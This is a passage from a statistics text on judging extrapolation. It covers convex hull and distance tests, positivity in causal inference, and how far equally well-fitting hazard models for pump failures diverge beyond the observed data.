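King and Zeng applied the tests to a large dataset on state failure. The outcome is whether a state begins to fail in a given year, so a model of this outcome estimates something close to a yearly hazard. The covariates are trade openness, infant mortality, population density, the share of the population in the military, the effectiveness of the legislature, and the form of government (autocracy, partial democracy or full democracy). Political scientists have long used such data to ask what would happen if a country changed its form of government. King and Zeng changed the form of government in one country-year at a time, left the other covariates unchanged, and tested the result against the real data.

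| Change | Country-years | Inside the hull | Average share of data nearby | The same, for targets inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full democracy to autocracy | 1,775 | 53.1% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Autocracy to full democracy | 4,039 | 17.6% | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| Partial democracy to autocracy | 1,376 | 80.5% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Autocracy to partial democracy | 4,039 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

Only 28.4% of the 5,814 country-years switched between full democracy and autocracy are inside the hull. For example, the data contain no autocracies similar enough to Canada to show what would have happened if Canada had become one in 1996. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 and Hungary as a full democracy in 1989 are both inside the hull. About a quarter of the data are within a distance of 0.1 of the Hungarian case, but almost no country-years are that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia.

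The difference between 53.1% and 17.6% comes from how the hull treats categories. A weighted average of countries counts as a full democracy only if all the weight is on full democracies, because any weight on other countries would make the category a fraction. The 17.6% is therefore the share of autocracies whose other covariates are within the hull of the full democracies, and the 53.1% is the share of full democracies whose other covariates are within the hull of the autocracies. There were more than twice as many autocracies, and they presumably covered a wider range of conditions.

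King and Zeng conclude that most inferences about the effects of democracy depend more on unverifiable model assumptions than on data. Their figures support this for changes between full democracy and autocracy. For a partial democracy that becomes an autocracy, four in five targets are inside the convex hull, so the problem is mostly sparse data.

Stoll, King and Zeng (2006) give a more extreme case in *WhatIf*, the paper that presents the software. They took 122 complete records of civil wars, with eleven covariates, from a study of UN peacekeeping by Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis. For each war, they reversed whether the UN had sent a certain kind of mission. None of the 122 resulting targets was inside the hull, and on average 1.3% of the data was near a target.

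Even 1.3% overstates how much data lies near the target. It amounts to about 1.6 wars, and one of them is always the war itself, which differs from the target in one covariate out of eleven. Its distance is therefore 0.09, just under the threshold of 0.11. The hull result is also less surprising than it looks, because only seven wars had such a mission. To lie inside the hull, each of the other 115, once reversed, would have to be a weighted average of those seven.

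### Do the tests detect bias?

Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides later challenged the tests. In their simulations, each unit had a 50% chance of receiving a treatment, so a comparison between treated and untreated units was unbiased. Yet the hull test placed more of the simulated data outside the hull as the number of covariates grew or the sample shrank. They concluded that the tests are too conservative and do not reliably indicate bias. They proposed calling a target an extrapolation only if it could never occur in the population the data came from, under an assumed distribution for that population.

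King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that their tests measure how much an answer depends on modelling choices, given the available data. The rival definition counts a target as an extrapolation only if it is impossible under the covariate's distribution. Suppose the observed values of a covariate are 0, 1 and 3. A value of 200 is possible under a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, so it would not be an extrapolation by that definition. Under a normal distribution every number is possible, so no target would ever be an extrapolation. King and Zeng also reran the simulations and found that the average distance from a unit to its nearest match in the other group grew under the same conditions that put more points outside the hull, so the test was responding to a real scarcity of comparable data.

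They concede that the rival definition can be reasonable if the analyst knows the population and the functional form, and knows that the form still holds at the target. The engineer knows none of these things. She wants the hazard at one target, so it helps her little that errors would cancel out over many imagined samples.

Sambanis and Michaelides are still right that a failed test is not evidence that an estimate is wrong. If the pumps' hazard is log-linear, the estimate of 48 failures per 10,000 hours at 60 °C is correct even though 60 °C is outside the hull. Their simulations also show how sensitive the tests are to the list of covariates. Adding one unrelated to the outcome can put a target outside the hull. King and Zeng correctly answer that the analyst must settle the list first, but that choice is difficult and requires judgement.

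### Many covariates

The hull test becomes less informative as the number of covariates grows. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point is inside the hull of N others approaches one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and zero if N is below it. This threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

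This happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its surface. The outer 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area of a disc but 92% of the volume of a 50-dimensional ball. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that a model must therefore extrapolate in this sense even to new points from the same source as its data.

With real data, new points can fall outside the hull more often than the theorem suggests. Balestriero and colleagues used a neural network to represent each image by 512 numbers, then checked what share of about 100,000 test images fell within the hull of a million training images. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% were inside. With 20, 26% were inside, and with 30, 1% were, although the theorem's threshold for 30 dimensions is only about 1,100 points. They attribute such results to the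 numbers more closely resembling draws from a normal distribution, whose thin tails contain few points to enclose a new one.

A target can lie outside the convex hull even when a single underlying quantity drives all the covariates. Balestriero and colleagues show that whether a new point falls inside the hull depends largely on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curve can bend through many dimensions. For example, the pressure that a centrifugal pump produces rises with the square of its speed. If the engineer records both for pumps that ran at speeds 1, 2 and 3, her rows are (1,1), (2,4) and (3,9). A pump at speed 2.5 has the row (2.5, 6.25). This is outside the hull, even though she has tested speeds on either side, because the lowest pressure in the hull at that speed is 6.5, the average of the pressures at 2 and 3. The peacekeeping data include both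 the number of factions in a war and its square, so a target can be matched only by averaging wars with exactly the same number of factions. King and Zeng advise against adding squares unless the analyst knows that the outcome depends on them.

Balestriero and colleagues infer that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will predict well, since image classifiers do very well there. This is convincing for images, but the researchers could check those predictions because the test images had correct labels and came from the same source as the training images. We have no outcomes for a pump at 60 °C. The classifiers' success shows that extrapolation can work, but we can't use it to tell whether extrapolation has worked in a case without outcomes.

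An analyst can judge how informative the hull test is for a particular dataset by testing each observed row against the hull of all the others. A target falling outside the hull is informative if only 2% of the rows fall outside in this check, but almost uninformative if 95% do. By this standard, the result for (2,4) is weak, because four of the five observed combinations are corners of the hull and would also fall outside the hull of the others. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), the test becomes useless once the covariates outnumber the observations.

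Distance is more useful than the hull test when there are many covariates. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images all fall outside the hull of the training images, but that the extent of the extrapolation is limited. Distance can separate such cases from targets that are far away, while the hull test groups them together. Keeping only covariates that plausibly affect the hazard is a more effective remedy. Plotting the data in two dimensions is no substitute. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods for making such plots to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner is inside the hull of the others, but the plots made many of them look surrounded.

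### Leverage and similarity measures

Leverage is a much older measure of remoteness than these tests. In a linear regression, the leverage of a point is the variance of the fitted value there divided by the variance of a single observation's error. It depends only on the covariates and grows with distance from their average, faster in directions where the data vary little. In the pump example, temperature and pressure rise together, so the data hardly vary in the direction of a cool pump at high pressure. The leverage of (2,4) is 5.9, whereas no observed combination exceeds 0.85. The average Gower distance to the five rows does not distinguish (2,4) from the observed combination (1,1), because it is 0.5 for both.

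Schrodt suggested that the variance of the prediction could replace the Gower distance. King and Zeng object that this variance, like the usual confidence interval, is valid only if the regression model is correct. For the pumps that ran at 1,000 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, leverage is lowest at 2,000, where there are no data, because a straight line through two well-measured ends is most precise in the middle. If the shaft has a critical speed there, the low variance doesn't mean the prediction is accurate.

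Ecologists face the same question when they predict where a species can live from places they have already surveyed. Some use King and Zeng's tests through *whatif*, a function in a package for mapping animal density. A common alternative, the multivariate environmental similarity surface, scores each covariate separately and takes the lowest score, which is negative if that covariate's value is outside the observed range. Many ordinary covariates therefore cannot mask an extreme one, as they can in the Gower distance. But this method misses unusual combinations of values, so ecologists look for those with the Mahalanobis distance, which ranks points in the same order as leverage.

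| Target | Each value within its range | Convex hull | Share of data nearby | Leverage, as a multiple of the observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 3, pressure 2.5 | Yes | Inside | 20% | 0.4 |
| Temperature 2, pressure 4 | Yes | Outside | 0% | 9.8 |
| 2,000 revolutions per minute | Yes | Inside | 0% | 0.5 |
| 3,400 revolutions per minute | No | Outside | 50% | 1.5 |

Chemists who predict a molecule's toxicity from its structure often measure how similar it is to the molecules in their data. For each pair, they divide the number of structural features the two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. This works for structures that have no natural numerical scale. However, a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its effects drastically, so even a very similar molecule may be a poor guide to the hazard.

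### Exposure, age and missing covariates

These tools show only whether the engineer has similar pumps against which to check the model's hazard. They don't use the failure data, so they can't show whether the hazard at a target is high or low. If she has no similar pumps, distance still matters, because King and Zeng prove that the farther the target is from the data, the more two models that fit equally well can disagree.

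The tests also count rows, whereas evidence about a hazard comes from exposure. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pumps are near the target and none of the 40 has failed. They make up 4% of the data however long they ran. Assuming the hazard is about the same throughout the neighbourhood, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 7.5 failures per 100,000 hours if each of the 40 ran for 1,000 hours, but 7,500 if each ran for one hour. The engineer should count the hours and failures near the target as well as the rows.

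Age can be a covariate in these tests. The engineer can divide each pump's record into 100-hour stretches and give each stretch its own row, with the pump's age and temperature. A 900-hour-old pump at 30 °C may then lie outside the hull, even though other pumps have reached that age and many have run at that temperature. This can happen, for example, if all the pumps at 30 °C were installed recently.

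The most serious limitation is that the tests cover only recorded covariates. A pump at the desert refinery could pass every test because it matches pumps in the data on temperature, pressure, speed and age. But if the air there is full of sand and the engineer never recorded dust, the pump still runs in conditions unlike those in her data.

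## Decide whether more data could fill the gap: positivity

The engineer's data contain no pump that ran at temperature 2 and pressure 4. Perhaps no customer has needed that combination yet, and one of the next thousand pumps will run at it. Or perhaps every pump has a valve that keeps the pressure below 4 until the fluid is hot, so collecting data on more of these pumps would not fill the gap. The hull test and the distance measure give the same result in both cases because they describe only the sample. Whether more data would help depends on the process that produces the samples. In causal inference, the study of what would happen under different actions, the relevant condition on that process is called positivity.

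### The formal condition

Researchers usually state positivity for a treatment that a person either receives (A = 1) or does not (A = 0). To estimate its average effect, they compare treated and untreated people with the same values z of the covariates Z that influence both treatment and outcome. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write the condition as

Pr(A = a | Z = z) ≥ ε > 0, for a = 0 and a = 1 and every z that occurs in the population,

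where ε is a small number that keeps the probabilities away from zero. If people with some value of z could never go untreated, their average outcome without treatment is undefined, and so is the average effect in the whole population. A sample has to meet a similar condition, with observed proportions in place of probabilities. If the condition fails in the population, it also fails in the sample, but it can fail in the sample alone.

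The engineer is not comparing treatments. She wants to carry a hazard from her existing customers to a refinery. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, give the condition for a task of this kind. In simplified notation, it is

Supp(X in the new population) ⊆ Supp(X in the old population),

where Supp, the support, is the set of covariate values that can occur. Their example is a model built on patients who had conventional radiotherapy, which doctors then use to predict how later patients, who had proton therapy, would have fared without it. Every combination of covariates among the later patients must have been possible among the earlier ones, whether or not it occurred. If nothing in the way the engineer's customers use their pumps could produce 60 °C, positivity fails for the refinery.

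### Random and structural violations

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, study 1,566 smokers, of whom 403 quit. None of the four white women aged 66 in the sample quit. At the overall quitting rate of 26%, there is about a 30% chance that none of four people would quit. Some women aged 65 and 69 did quit, so there is no reason to think women aged 66 could not. This is a random violation of positivity, where a value could have occurred but did not.

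In a structural violation, the value cannot occur. Hernán and Robins give the example of a study that tests whether a workplace chemical raises mortality. The researchers must account for whether people are off work, because those people tend to be sicker. But people cannot be exposed to the chemical while they are off work, so enrolling more of them will not add anyone who was exposed.

More data of the same kind make a random violation less likely, but *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) notes that a structural violation would remain even with an infinite sample. As the sample grows, Manski's band around the target will eventually contain observations if the gap is random, but not if it is structural.

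Researchers cannot tell from the sample alone which kind of gap it has. Zivich and colleagues show this with a table of 246 people in four groups, one of which has 15 treated members and no untreated ones. It may be that nobody in that group can go untreated in the population, or that 1% do and the sample happened to include none of them. At 1%, a group of 15 would contain no untreated people 86% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing even one, the researchers would need about 300 people in the group, or 4,900 in the whole sample, so even a random gap can be impractical to fill.

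Telling the two kinds of violation apart requires background knowledge and sometimes judgement. For example, doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to patients with a known allergy, so the probability of treatment is not exactly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation.

Researchers disagree about whether extrapolation can help with a structural gap. Schnitzer and Talbot (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, attribute such gaps to an ill-defined target population and write that no statistical procedure can fix them. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, think that extrapolating from neighbouring values can mitigate them but requires another assumption. The disagreement largely disappears once we ask whether the missing outcome exists. Nobody could estimate the effect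 of pregnancy on people who cannot become pregnant, because no such effect exists. A pump at 60 °C does have a hazard, even if none of the engineer's customers could run one at that temperature, and a correct model would predict it. But if the gap is structural, no future data from those customers would show that a model's prediction at 60 °C was wrong.

Hernán and Robins describe a similar case, in which researchers want to know how patients fare with surgeons who have done at least ten heart transplants. If every surgeon in the data has done between five and nine, the researchers might argue that surgeons learn nothing relevant after the fifth, but a similar argument would be hard to defend if every surgeon had done only one. Either argument has to rest on knowledge of surgery, because the data include no surgeon with ten or more transplants.

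### Why a continuous covariate blurs the distinction

If the engineer's thermometer reads to a thousandth of a degree, she probably has no pump at exactly 24.317 °C, and no realistic amount of data would cover every reading. Even with coarse categories, the number of combinations grows quickly as covariates are added. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of a benefits programme with seven covariates of two to five categories each. The study would need at least 8,640 people to cover every combination, with and without benefits. With age as a continuous covariate, no finite number would be enough.

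For a continuous treatment or covariate, the formal condition uses a probability density instead of a probability. This works for the process itself, which has zero density at temperatures it cannot produce. But the analyst has to estimate the density from a sample, and *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) points out that the estimate depends on her method, because exact values do not repeat. Ring and Schomaker observe that if positivity were taken literally, any finite sample would violate it almost everywhere. They ask instead how much data lie close enough to a given value to be informative.

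Their diagnostic gives each unit the covariate value that the question concerns, then adds up the observations around the resulting point. An observation at exactly that point counts as 1, and more distant ones count for less. With one covariate and the bell-shaped curve they recommend, an observation at distance d counts as

2^(−(d/h)²),

where h is the distance at which it counts for half. Ring and Schomaker call the total the number of effective data points. As a rule of thumb, they set h to half a standard deviation for the treatment and one standard deviation for other covariates, and they suggest halving both as a worst case.

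Suppose 50 pumps ran at 20 °C and 50 at 30 °C. The standard deviation is 5 °C, so using temperature as the treatment gives h = 2.5 °C.

| Half-distance h | Effective data points at 25 °C | At 35 °C | At 60 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 °C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 °C | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 98 | 91 | 40 |

With h = 30 °C, the target of 60 °C has as much support as if 40 pumps had run there. The analyst chooses h according to how far she is willing to extrapolate, so if she already trusts her model over 30 °C, she will get a reassuring result. Ring and Schomaker acknowledge this drawback but argue that anyone who fits a curve makes a similar assumption without stating it. The diagnostic is most convincing when support stays near zero for every h she could defend. She still needs the hull test, because the diagnostic gives the same total whether the observations surround the target or all lie on one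 side.

Ring and Schomaker simulated 350 units with a yes-or-no covariate and a continuous treatment. When the two groups' treatment values did not overlap at all, support was near zero everywhere, and both methods' estimates were far from the true curve. When the groups barely overlapped, support was still poor, but one method did well because its parametric assumptions were correct. Poor support, like a poor result on the hull test, therefore does not show that an estimate is wrong.

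Ring and Schomaker also applied the diagnostic to 58 children in Zambia and Uganda who were taking the HIV drug efavirenz. They asked how often treatment would fail to suppress the virus if every child had a drug concentration of 1 mg/L twelve hours after a dose. Four children had fewer than 1.4 effective data points, and three of these were the only children in the sample who did not follow the treatment plan. When the analysis also separated children by how fast they metabolise the drug, those with slow metabolism had little support because, on the recommended dose, their concentration cannot fall that low in twelve hours.

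Recruiting more children would eventually provide matches for the three who did not follow the plan, but not for slow metabolisers on the recommended dose. Support was low in both groups, so telling the two problems apart requires knowledge of pharmacology. Ring and Schomaker think truly structural violations are extremely rare, because somebody usually breaks the rules. A slow metaboliser who skipped doses might reach 1 mg/L, but would be a poor guide to one who took every dose.

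### Positivity among the units still at risk

The hazard at time t concerns only units that have not yet had the event, so positivity must hold at every time the question covers. At each of these times, a unit at the target value must have a non-zero chance of still being event-free and under observation.

Suppose 100 pumps start at 20 °C and 100 at 30 °C, with constant hazards of 3 and 6 failures per 10,000 pump-hours. After 5,000 hours, about 22 of the cooler pumps and 5 of the hotter ones are still running. After 10,000 hours, about 5 cooler pumps remain and probably no hotter ones. This gap is random, and more data could fill it, since about 25 of 10,000 pumps started at 30 °C would still be running. But if the maintenance plan requires replacing every pump at 30 °C after 4,000 hours, adding pumps can't provide data on the hazard at that temperature at 5,000 hours. A Cox model still gives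 a hazard ratio for that time, because it assumes the ratio is constant and estimates it from earlier failures.

The survivors may also differ from the units that failed. In a hypothetical trial described by Hernán and Robins, heart transplants prevent early deaths and have no direct effect on later ones. Some patients have genes that protect them throughout. Patients without these genes often die early if untreated, but the transplant keeps many of them alive. The treated survivors are therefore less likely than the untreated survivors to have the protective genes, and their later hazard is higher although the transplant does no harm. With pumps, heat might quickly destroy every poorly sealed unit. Positivity would then fail at later times for poorly sealed pumps at 30 °C, and an engineer who had not recorded the seals would see only a low hazard among the survivors.

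If the covariate changes over time, the data have to support its whole history. Ring and Schomaker considered a concentration of 1 mg/L at each of four times and found some support for it for most children. When they raised the third value to 10 mg/L, almost no support remained from that time on.

### Warning signs under weighting and regression

Inverse probability weighting adjusts for covariates by weighting each unit by one divided by the probability of the treatment it received. If one in a hundred pumps at dusty sites runs at 30 °C, that pump gets a weight of 100, and the estimate for hot pumps depends heavily on whether it fails. Extreme weights are therefore a common sign that positivity nearly fails. Analysts can express the problem as an effective sample size, usually the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one pump has a weight of 100 and 99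 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four.

As another check, Hernán and Robins recommend multiplying each weight by the overall probability of the treatment received and confirming that the results average 1. In their smoking study, these weights ranged from 0.33 to 4.30 and averaged 1.00, even though no 66-year-old white woman had quit. Their model had estimated the probability of quitting for this group from the other smokers.

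A complete violation can be harder to notice than a near one. In the table of 246 people from Zivich and colleagues, the largest weight calculated from the observed proportions is 4, and the weights average 0.975 after the adjustment. No extreme weight appears because the group with no untreated members has nobody who could receive one for going untreated. Hofstede also finds that effective sample size cannot detect severe violations. The weighted average risk for untreated people, 41%, describes only the other three groups, while the average for treated people describes all four. Hernán and Robins explain that the difference between two such averages has no causal meaning.

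A software setting can determine whether the analyst notices the problem. Zivich and colleagues estimated the treatment probabilities with a random forest. When they required at least ten people in each final group, the results were close to those of a simple regression. Lowering the minimum to five could produce a probability of zero, which made the calculation fail with a division by zero.

Outcome regression predicts the outcome from the treatment and covariates, so it can return an estimate for an empty group without raising an error. In the same table, a logistic regression fitted to the untreated people, with no interaction between the two covariates, predicts a risk of 51% for the group with no untreated people. The 95% interval is 23% to 78%. Both the risk and the interval depend on the assumption that the covariates do not interact, which cannot be tested with data from the other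 three groups. A narrower interval would not be reassuring either, since Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and responding to violations in the positivity assumption*, warn that sparse data can increase bias without increasing variance.

Whether a regression fails visibly depends on the kind of covariate. Meijerink and colleagues point out that a model from a hospital that treats no patients with a certain tumour location cannot make predictions for them, because it has no coefficient for that location. A model fitted only to adults still gives a prediction for a 16-year-old, because age is a number. Temperature is also a number, so a regression gives a hazard at 60 °C even though the engineer has no pumps at that temperature. Weighting gives no estimate there because there are no pumps to weight.

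### Sort the gap before collecting more data

The engineer can sort a gap in four steps.

1. Find out what determines the covariate's value, such as customers' orders, a thermostat or a maintenance plan.
2. Look for any unit from the same process at or near the target, including units that someone left out of the dataset. A single genuine case shows that the value can occur.
3. If nothing rules the value out but no unit has it, work out how rare it might be. By the 3/n rule, if none of 1,000 comparable pumps had the value, its probability is probably below 0.3%. If filling the gap would take more pumps than anyone will ever build, treat it as structural.
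4. If a rule or a physical limit excludes the value, ask whether somebody could remove the obstacle or whether time will. If so, the gap is structural only for now.

| Gap | Kind | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| No pump at temperature 2 and pressure 4, although customers could order one | Random | More pumps from the same customers |
| No pump at 60 °C, because a thermostat stops pumps at 35 °C | Structural for now | A test without the thermostat |
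| No five-year-old pump of a model launched two years ago | Structural for now | Three more years of observation |
| No pump running at 150 °C, because the housing melts at 120 °C | Structural | Nothing, for this design |

While a gap remains, she needs bounds, outside information, or a narrower question. If the gap is structural for now, she can widen the observed range, but someone then has to run pumps at a temperature where their hazard is unknown.

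## Compare models that fit the data equally well

An engineer who has to give an estimate beyond her data can measure how much it depends on her choice of equation by fitting several models and comparing their predictions at the target. The hull and distance measures can only indicate that the estimate may depend heavily on that choice.

### How far apart two models can be

King and Zeng define model dependence at a target x as the distance between the predictions of two plausible models, |g₁(x) − g₂(x)|. They count the models as plausible if both fit the data reasonably well, and about equally well at the centre c of the data or of a large cluster near the target, so that g₁(c) ≈ g₂(c).

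Their proof needs one more assumption, which is that each model has a bounded slope. Between c and x, the first model's prediction changes by at most L₁ per unit of the covariate, and the second's by at most L₂. We can write the difference at the target as

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(c)] − [g₂(x) − g₂(c)] + [g₁(c) − g₂(c)].

If the target is at distance d from c, the first bracket is at most L₁d in size and the second at most L₂d. The third is close to zero because the models agree at c. Therefore

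|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ about (L₁ + L₂)d.

The maximum disagreement between two such models grows in proportion to distance from the observed range. Two models reach this maximum only if one rises as steeply as its bound allows while the other falls as steeply as its own bound allows. Another pair might agree at every distance, or separate and then cross again. Even where two models agree, both could be wrong.

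The slope assumption also rules out sudden jumps. King and Zeng call it quite weak because most equations in social science satisfy it. The assumption is stronger for a real hazard, which might jump at the temperature where a seal fails.

### Three models and one target

Suppose the engineer grades the load on each pump and has 10,000 unit-years of exposure at each of loads 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 10, 20, 30 and 50 failures respectively. A customer wants to run pumps at load 8. She fits three models, each with two coefficients: a log-linear hazard exp(a + bx), a straight line a + bx, and a power law axᵇ. The hazards in this table are in failures per 1,000 unit-years.

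| | Observed | Log-linear | Straight line | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Load 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Load 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Load 4 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Load 8 (target) | No data | 38.1 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| 95% interval at load 8 | – | 15 to 97 | 7 to 12 | 6 to 18 |
| Log-likelihood relative to the log-linear model | – | 0 | −0.34 | −0.20 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed counts under the fitted model. The log-linear model has the highest log-likelihood, but it exceeds the straight line's by only 0.34, which makes the counts 1.4 times as probable under the log-linear model. This is very weak evidence. Few people would conclude that a coin has two heads after seeing it land heads once, even though that result is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one.

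At load 8, however, the log-linear hazard is four times the straight-line hazard, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. If the engineer reported only one interval, she would exclude every value in the other, even though the data give her very little reason to prefer either model.

We can check the slope bound on these two models. At load 4 they differ by about 0.5 failures per 1,000 unit-years. Between loads 4 and 8, the straight line has a slope of 1.2 and the log-linear hazard has a slope of at most 19.3, so at load 8 the models can differ by at most 0.5 + (19.3 + 1.2) × 4, or about 83. The actual difference is 29. The bound is loose partly because it allows for one model rising while the other falls, but both of these models rise.

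The engineer got the slope of 19.3 by extrapolating the log-linear model to load 8. She doesn't know the slope of the true hazard there. The steepest rise in her data is 2 failures per 1,000 unit-years, between loads 3 and 4. If she assumed that the hazard never rises faster than that, it could be no more than 13 at load 8. But that assumption would rule out the log-linear model, which fits her data best.

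### Add a quadratic term

The log-linear interval of 15 to 97 assumes that the log hazard is exactly straight. The engineer can relax this assumption by adding a quadratic term, which makes the hazard exp(a + bx + cx²). The estimate of c is −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with a bend in either direction. The log-likelihood improves by only 0.04.

At load 8, the estimate falls from 38 to 17 failures per 1,000 unit-years, and the 95% interval now runs from 0.06 to about 4,700. At the lower limit, a pump would fail about once in 17,000 years, and at the upper limit about once every eleven weeks. The earlier interval, from the same data, was narrow because the engineer had fixed c at zero.

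Most analysts would drop the quadratic term because it barely improves the fit. This is sensible for predicting failures at load 3. At load 8, dropping it shrinks the ratio of the interval's upper limit to its lower limit from about 79,000 to 6.4, although the analysts have learned nothing about that load.

### Why information criteria cannot choose

Analysts commonly choose between models with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is

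AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of coefficients.

A lower AIC is better. The second part of the AIC penalises every coefficient, so adding one lowers the AIC only if it improves the fit enough. Adding the quadratic term lowers the first part by 0.08 and raises the second by 2, so the AIC is better without it. The three original models have two coefficients each, so their ranking depends only on likelihood, and their AICs differ by less than 0.7.

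The AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data of the same kind, which here means more failures at loads 1 to 4. *Diffusion piecewise exponential models for survival extrapolation using Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that such criteria therefore don't guarantee accurate extrapolations of survival over time.

As with the pumps at 20 °C and 30 °C, more data at the same loads would not determine the hazard at load 8. If the engineer had a hundred times as many failures in the same proportions, the log-linear model's log-likelihood would be higher than the straight line's by 34 units, a decisive difference. But the log-linear model clearly would not fit either, since it predicts about 1,830 failures at load 2 and she would have seen 2,000. She would need new models, and these could disagree just as widely at load 8.

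A model with a much lower AIC can still extrapolate worse. In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015) fed moth larvae different doses of a bacterium that kills insects. They fitted two standard models to the data from doses that killed more than 20% of the larvae, chose the one with the lower AIC, and compared its predictions with the deaths they had observed at lower doses. In their second experiment, the chosen model's AIC was 55 points lower, but it overestimated mortality at the next dose down by 160%. Based on the published coefficients, it predicted about 25% mortality and the rejected model would have predicted about 15%, when the true figure was about 10%. Both models assume that each bacterium acts independently, but these bacteria help one another by releasing toxins.

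Choosing a model by fit can give a poor estimate even when the true model is among the candidates. In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2020) simulated cancer trials and fitted eight survival models to each. In one scenario, the data came from a Weibull distribution, one of the eight, and the true mean time to progression or death was 5.8 months. The model with the lowest AIC gave an average estimate of 8.1 months, and in one run in twenty its estimate was more than 22 months. The BIC, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, did better when follow-up was longer, but Gallacher and colleagues still advise against choosing on fit alone. Their study concerns extrapolation in time rather than across a covariate.

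### Cross-validation

In cross-validation, the analyst fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the engineer holds out pumps at random, the test covers the same four loads and has the same limitation as the AIC. She can imitate extrapolation more closely by holding out the highest load. She observed 50 failures at load 4. When fitted to loads 1 to 3, the log-linear model predicts 52 failures at that load, and the other two models each predict 40.

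This is weak evidence for the log-linear model. If the true expected number were 40, she would still see 50 or more failures about 7% of the time, and the 40 is an estimate from only 60 failures. The test also extrapolates by only one unit, whereas the target is four units beyond the data. A hazard that is log-linear up to load 4 and constant above it would do equally well in this test but would predict 5 failures per 1,000 unit-years at load 8 instead of 38.

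Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes that uncertainty about the model typically remains even after cross-validation. He adds that cross-validation may not be feasible in small samples, where this uncertainty is greatest.

### Model averaging

An analyst can average the predictions of several models instead of choosing one. This helps because treating the best-fitting model as certain makes the results look too precise. *bmd*, which describes software for estimating harmful doses, reports that intervals calculated this way cover the true value less often than they should.

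One common method gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. The log-linear model, the power law and the straight line get weights of 39%, 32% and 28%. The weighted average hazard at load 8 is 21 failures per 1,000 unit-years, far from all three models' predictions. If the engineer averages the log hazards instead, she gets 17. *marp* (2026), which describes software for estimating the time between recurring events, notes that averaging on a different scale estimates a different quantity. It also warns against reading the weights as probabilities that the models are true.

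The average also depends heavily on which models are in the set. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth model, in which the log hazard is linear in the square of the load. Its log-likelihood is only 0.64 below that of the log-linear model, so it gets a weight of 17%. It predicts 408 failures per 1,000 unit-years at load 8, so including it raises the average from 21 to 88.

A Bayesian analyst also gives each model a prior weight, which expresses how plausible the analyst considered it before seeing the data. White, Cote and colleagues (2008), in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, suggest that information from outside the dataset can help set these weights. Such information might be relevant to load 8, whereas the likelihood can only compare the models at loads 1 to 4. The analyst cannot avoid this judgement by including every possible model. Draper points out that even for ten yes-or-no observations,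 the set of all possible models has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many for the data to identify the plausible models.

Averaging also fails when all the models are wrong in the same direction. Draper describes a working group of 43 economists and energy experts who used ten leading models in 1980 to predict oil prices. Under the group's central scenario, the average prediction for 1986 was about $39, and the spread between models implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Part of this error came from the choice of scenario, because one of the group's eleven other scenarios was fairly close to what happened. The spread between models under the central scenario also left out uncertainty about which scenario would occur.

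### Choose the set of models

The engineer can't use a score to pick the right model at load 8, so she has to decide which models to compare, and that choice matters more than how she weights them. If she had tried only the straight line and the power law, she would have found a difference of 14% and might have called the estimate robust. The difference is small because the two models have nearly the same shape.

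King and Zeng raised this objection against critics who tried one alternative model, found little change and concluded that the distance tests were wrong. The original model of the peacekeeping data implied that UN missions help most after short wars. King and Zeng had found that adding an interaction between the mission and the length of the war changed this result, so that missions appeared to help most after wars of about ten years. Measures of fit gave no clear reason to prefer either model.

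The set should therefore include models whose curves take different shapes beyond the data. *Overcoming Model Uncertainty*, a paper on dose-response studies, lists several standard equations to start from, including a straight line, an accelerating exponential and two curves that level off. The engineer should add a model with a threshold at which the hazard starts to behave differently. The models in this table all fit her data about equally well.

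| Shape | Model | Log-likelihood relative to the log-linear model | Failures per 1,000 unit-years at load 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
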